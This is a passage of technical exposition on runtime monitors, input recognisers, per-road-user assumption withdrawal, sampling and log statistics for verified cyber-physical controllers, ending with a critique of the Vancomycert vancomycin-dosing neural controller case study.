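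The method produces three kinds of monitor. A *controller monitor* checks an action before the machine carries it out. A *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the machine moved as predicted. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the next state would still satisfy the invariant if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

In a simulation with readings every two seconds, the controller chose too large a flow at 4 seconds, and the controller monitor replaced it with a command to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, extra water flowed in at 0.05. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's chosen flow was permitted. The model monitor raised the alarm at 14 seconds, and draining could still keep the tank safe because the disturbance was small.

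Teuber and colleagues prove in advance that a neural network never triggers its controller monitor from a state inside the invariant. The network still needs a model monitor, because their proof assumes the physics model is correct.

The monitors need little computation. The controller monitor for a cruise control has 78 arithmetic and logical operations, and the prover derived it in 3.3 seconds. Monitors for the whole model can be much larger. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operations for a system that enforces speed limits.

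Deciding how much error to tolerate takes more work. Real sensors and valves never match an equation exactly, so a monitor for the exact model would raise constant false alarms. Engineers therefore extend the model with limits on sensor error, clock drift and disturbances. The monitor then raises an alarm only if no combination of errors and disturbances within those limits explains the readings. Wider limits reduce false alarms but let more real deviations go undetected.

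Someone also has to turn the formula into machine code without mistakes, which Mitsch and Platzer left to future work. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generate verified programs for this and test them on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the surroundings behave as modeled, which the monitors check during use.

### An alarm that comes too late

In the wet-road example, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 8, a model monitor with a tolerance of 1 m/s would raise an alarm after half a second, when the car is travelling at 37.5 m/s instead of the predicted 36. But by then the car needs 141 metres to stop and has only 80.6. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so the alarm does not prevent the crash.

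The same monitor could have prevented the crash by detecting the weak brakes earlier in the trip. Suppose the car brakes fully from 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres. After half a second its speed is 17.5 m/s instead of the expected 16, so the monitor raises an alarm, and the car stops closing the gap with 20 metres to spare. The controller can then keep the longer gaps that weak brakes require. This works only if the car brakes hard at a harmless moment, because braking gently at 4 m/s² doesn't show whether the brakes can reach 8 m/s².

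A prediction monitor gives an earlier warning but predicts only one control step ahead. If the brakes stay weak, the engineer also has to prove that the fallback works with weak brakes. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. In that case, a fallback can only reduce the harm.

Monitors are also limited to what sensors measure. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.8 m/s, errors in two readings can account for a difference of 1.6 m/s, so the monitor accepts 37.5 m/s where the proof predicted 36. It accepts another 1.5 m/s discrepancy over the next half-second for the same reason. Over the full second the discrepancy grows to 3 m/s, which is more than the permitted errors can explain, but a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings misses it.

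Mitsch and Platzer later extended their method, in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that the monitors become subtler for these systems. No monitor can check a quantity that does not affect the sensor readings, just as the neuron-range monitor gave no warning when snow hid a bend in the road.

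### Refusing invalid input

An engineer who controls how data enter a system can refuse any input that breaks the invariant. In *language-theoretic security*, an approach to writing secure software, engineers define the valid inputs with an exact grammar. A small program, the recogniser, checks each complete input against the grammar before any other code uses any part of it. The recogniser rejects invalid input and doesn't repair it, since a repair is a guess about what the sender meant.

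A check needs to run before the code it protects. In the Postgres fault, the program's check came after the division that crashed the server. Many programs scatter their checks through the code that processes the input, so part of a bad message may already have taken effect when a check fails.

The recogniser and the component behind it must also interpret the input in the same way. Suppose a loan application gives the number of open accounts twice, first as 3 and then as 300. If the recogniser reads the first number and the classifier reads the second, the classifier uses an unchecked number. The engineer can avoid this by passing the classifier the recogniser's decoded record instead of the original text. Simple grammars help too, because for complicated ones no algorithm can always determine whether two recognisers accept the same inputs.

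Enforcing an invariant causes problems if it wrongly rules out many genuine inputs. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from network records rejected 1.7 per cent of the held-out test records. At that rate, a system that handles 10 million such records a day would refuse 170,000 of them. Enforcement lets the engineer count these exceptions, but somebody still has to decide how to handle them, since blocking them interrupts legitimate traffic and letting them through removes the protection.

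A recogniser also accepts false statements in the correct format, such as an invented income. And rejecting a message does not change the physical situation. If the recogniser discards an implausible speed reading, the car is still moving and the controller has one fewer reading.

### Withdrawing an assumption about one road user

When a self-driving car meets a speeding driver, it can stop assuming that the driver obeys the speed limit. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, calculate every place that each nearby road user could reach in the next few seconds without breaking certain assumptions. Some assumptions are physical, such as a limit on acceleration, and others come from traffic law. The car may follow only a path that avoids all these places. The method also adds imaginary road users wherever a real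 one could be hidden from view.

When a road user breaks an assumption, the software loosens or drops it for that road user alone. The table gives some of the rules and how often the software applied them on public roads near Munich.

| Assumption | Initial limit | After a violation | Share of detected road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle's acceleration or braking | 8 m/s² | Measured value plus 0.5 m/s² | 0.03% |
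| Motor vehicle's speed | 1.2 times the speed limit | Measured multiple plus 0.1 | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicle does not reverse | No faster than 1 m/s backwards | Dropped | 2.01% |
| Pedestrian's acceleration | 1 m/s² | Measured value plus 0.5 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclist stays on the mapped road | Always | Dropped | 31.07% |

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h. The software first assumes that no car exceeds 60 km/h, so none can travel more than 50 metres in three seconds. If it measures a car at 70 km/h, it raises the assumed maximum speed for that car to 1.5 times the limit, or 75 km/h. That car could now travel about 62 metres in three seconds, and the self-driving car has to keep the extra 12 metres free. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a page about an earlier version of the tool, explains that removing assumptions automatically leaves the self-driving car less room to drive.

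A self-driving car could avoid relying on wrong assumptions by expecting the worst from every road user. According to *Don't double it* (2026), early systems did this for hidden traffic, for example by planning for an infinitely long vehicle that emerges at top speed. Cars that plan this way can be too cautious, get stuck in dense traffic, or become dangerous because other drivers cannot predict them. Withdrawing assumptions separately for each road user limits the extra caution to those who have given a reason for it.

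However, the software reacts only after a violation, and the first violation may cause a crash. In Koschi and Althoff's parking-lot tests, every path ended in a stop, and the car kept to its last approved path whenever it could not find a new one. In one test, this made it stop in front of a pedestrian. But the software had approved that path under the old assumptions, so the path may no longer be safe if the pedestrian moves faster than those assumptions allow. If a collision becomes inevitable, Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode that tries to reduce the harm.

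Most of the violations on public roads came from measurement errors or incomplete maps, not from people breaking rules. In one case, the map had no lane for a cyclist beside the car, so the software dropped the assumption that the cyclist would stay on the road. The software also lacked information about right of way, so it predicted that an oncoming vehicle might cross the car's lane. It then found no safe path. Such situations were rare, and the test car never had to act on them, because the researchers calculated the paths afterwards from recordings.

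### Inspecting some of what the invariant excludes

An overseer can also prepare for a wrong invariant before the system goes into use. In the example with 10,000 cells, she inspected 7,000 and skipped 3,000, though 100 of those could occur. Suppose she also inspects a random 300 of the skipped cells, which adds about 4 per cent to her work. If all 300 pass, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system misbehaves in at most 28 of the 3,000.

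She still doesn't know which skipped cells can occur, and in the worst case all 28 are among the 100 that can. If the 6,000 reachable cells come up equally often, the chance of harm from a cell outside the invariant is at most 28/6,000, or 0.47 per cent per use. Without the sample, she had to assume harm in all 100, which gave 1.7 per cent. The sample lowers the limit on the harm a false invariant could do, but it isn't evidence that the invariant is true.

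The same approach works for security alerts that a tool has dismissed. Zhou and colleagues' tool dropped 90 alerts for programs in Go. At half an hour each, an analyst could read a random 30 of them in 15 hours. If none of the 30 were real, she could be 95 per cent confident that at most seven of the 90 were. That is a weak result for two days' work, so small samples are mainly useful for finding out that a tool is badly wrong.

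An overseer who has some idea of how the invariant might fail can choose better cells to inspect than random sampling would. Many errors are a matter of degree, such as brakes somewhat weaker than expected, and lead first to states just outside the invariant. For the braking car, these are states with a gap slightly below v²/16. The car may be unable to avoid a collision there, but full braking is still the right response. Checking for full braking in these states would expose the network that stops braking after half a second, which passed the original audit. It also makes sense to inspect cells where a failure would do the most damage, even if the system seems very unlikely to reach them.

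Some excluded inputs have no obvious correct response, and for these a weak requirement may be enough, such as "never accelerate" or "refuse the application". If a solver can prove the property without the invariant, the overseer needs no sample.

### Deriving the invariant again after a change

Ariane 5 failed because engineers kept a claim that had been true of Ariane 4. An engineer can avoid this by recording the facts each invariant depends on and deriving the invariant again when any of them changes. For the braking car, those facts would include the brakes, the tyres, the load, the road surface and the half-second between decisions.

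The new derivation can change what counts as acceptable behaviour, even in states that the audit has already covered. Suppose the closing speed is 20 m/s and the gap is 45 metres. With brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², the control envelope allows the car to hold its speed for another half-second, because 16 × (45 − 10) = 560 is more than 20² = 400. With brakes that manage only 5 m/s², the envelope forbids it, because 10 × (45 − 10) = 350 is less than 400. A network that holds its speed there passes the old audit and fails the new one. The engineer therefore has to repeat the network check, and perhaps the training, as well as the proof. She should also repeat the vacuity check, in case the revised assumptions contradict each other.

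A list of recorded facts doesn't help with changes that nobody announces, such as worn tyres or a new habit among users. The other remedies can help detect these changes, because each produces something to count. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent alarms from a model monitor as a sign that engineers should revise the model. Refused inputs and withdrawn assumptions can be similar signs. When software drops an assumption for 31 per cent of cyclists, an engineer should probably correct the maps before she writes a new rule about cyclists.

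### What a clean log proves

A log without violations is evidence that the invariant still holds. Suppose a system has logged 3 million inputs without a violation. If each input breaks the invariant with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a log is (1 − p)^3,000,000. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/3,000,000, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. The overseer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about one in a million.

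At 10 million inputs a day, a rate of one in a million still means ten violations daily. The whole log covers only about seven hours of use. To support a stronger claim, the overseer needs a longer log without violations:

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Inputs needed | Time at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 violations a day on average | 3 million | 7 hours |
| Fewer than 1 a day | 30 million | 3 days |
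| Fewer than 1 a year | 11 billion | 3 years |

One genuine violation proves the invariant false, though it may still be useful as a statement about how often the property holds. A single violation in 3 million inputs raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 1.6 in a million.

The calculation requires future inputs to resemble those in the log. A log from a dry summer gives no upper bound on violations in winter. It also gives no upper bound on the violations caused by an attacker, who can find one input that breaks the invariant and send it 10 million times a day.

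The inputs may also be far from independent. A camera that takes 20 images per second records 3 million in about 42 hours. If these come from 100 trips, and the weather and road hardly change during a trip, the log is closer to 100 observations than to 3 million, so it shows only that fewer than about 3 per cent of trips break the invariant.

A log can also contain no violations because of how it was produced. If an engineer learned the invariant from the same records, none of them will violate it, so she has to test it on new ones. If a filter removes invalid inputs before the system writes the log, she should count them at the filter, because they will never appear in the log.

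### Patients outside the proved range

The 2026 case study *Vancomycert* states which patients its proof covers but describes no mechanism for excluding the others. Its controller sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. Every 12 hours, a neural network uses five facts about the patient to select a dose.

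Each dose raises the concentration in the blood to a peak, after which its effect declines. The proof requires the current concentration, plus the peak that the new dose would add, to stay within a safe limit. If the next dose comes after that peak, the concentration is again within the limit when the network next decides. The condition is therefore an inductive invariant, and it covers any number of doses. A verifier checks that the network's doses meet the condition for every patient within these ranges:

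| Reading | Range covered |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| Drug concentration at the start | Zero to the safe limit |

The proof doesn't cover a patient who weighs 105 kg, but the network would still calculate a dose, since it accepts any five numbers. Even the training data included simulated patients slightly older than the proof covers, up to 90 years old.

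Patients can also leave the verified range by recovering. Healthy adults usually have about 4,000 to 11,000 white cells per microlitre. If a patient's count falls from 15,000 to 6,000, the treatment is probably working, but the proof does not cover the next dose. *Vancomycert* argues that changes in temperature and white cells do not affect safety, because the safety condition concerns only the drug concentration. That is correct inside the ranges, where the verifier has covered every combination, but the network may respond to a count below its range with a dose that nobody has checked.

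A simple guard could compare all five readings with their ranges before each dose and refer the patient to a clinician if any is out of range. It would refer many recovering patients, so the developers would do better to widen the ranges and run the verifier again.

A range check cannot protect against errors in the model of the body. The proof treats the body as a single volume and assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for most serious infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also assumes that a patient's absorption and elimination rates are known and constant, but vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which eliminate it, so the elimination rate can fall during treatment.

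Suppose a patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour. If kidney damage halves the elimination rate, a first dose that should just reach the safe limit would exceed it by about 10 per cent around three hours after it is taken. A blood test before the next dose would reveal the problem, because the concentration would be 73 per cent higher than the model predicts. A model monitor based on that test would miss the first excess but could prevent the next one.

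The obvious fallback is to withhold the next dose. This lowers the drug concentration, but withholding doses for long would leave the infection untreated, and the proof covers only overdoses. A clinician would have to take over while someone estimates the new elimination rate. Under the developers' specification, the user supplies the elimination rates when running the verifier, so rechecking the network for this patient would not require a new proof.

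*Vancomycert* presents the controller as a test case for verification methods, not as a product. The developers trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A hospital version would need the guard, the blood tests and a plan for patients the controller can no longer treat.
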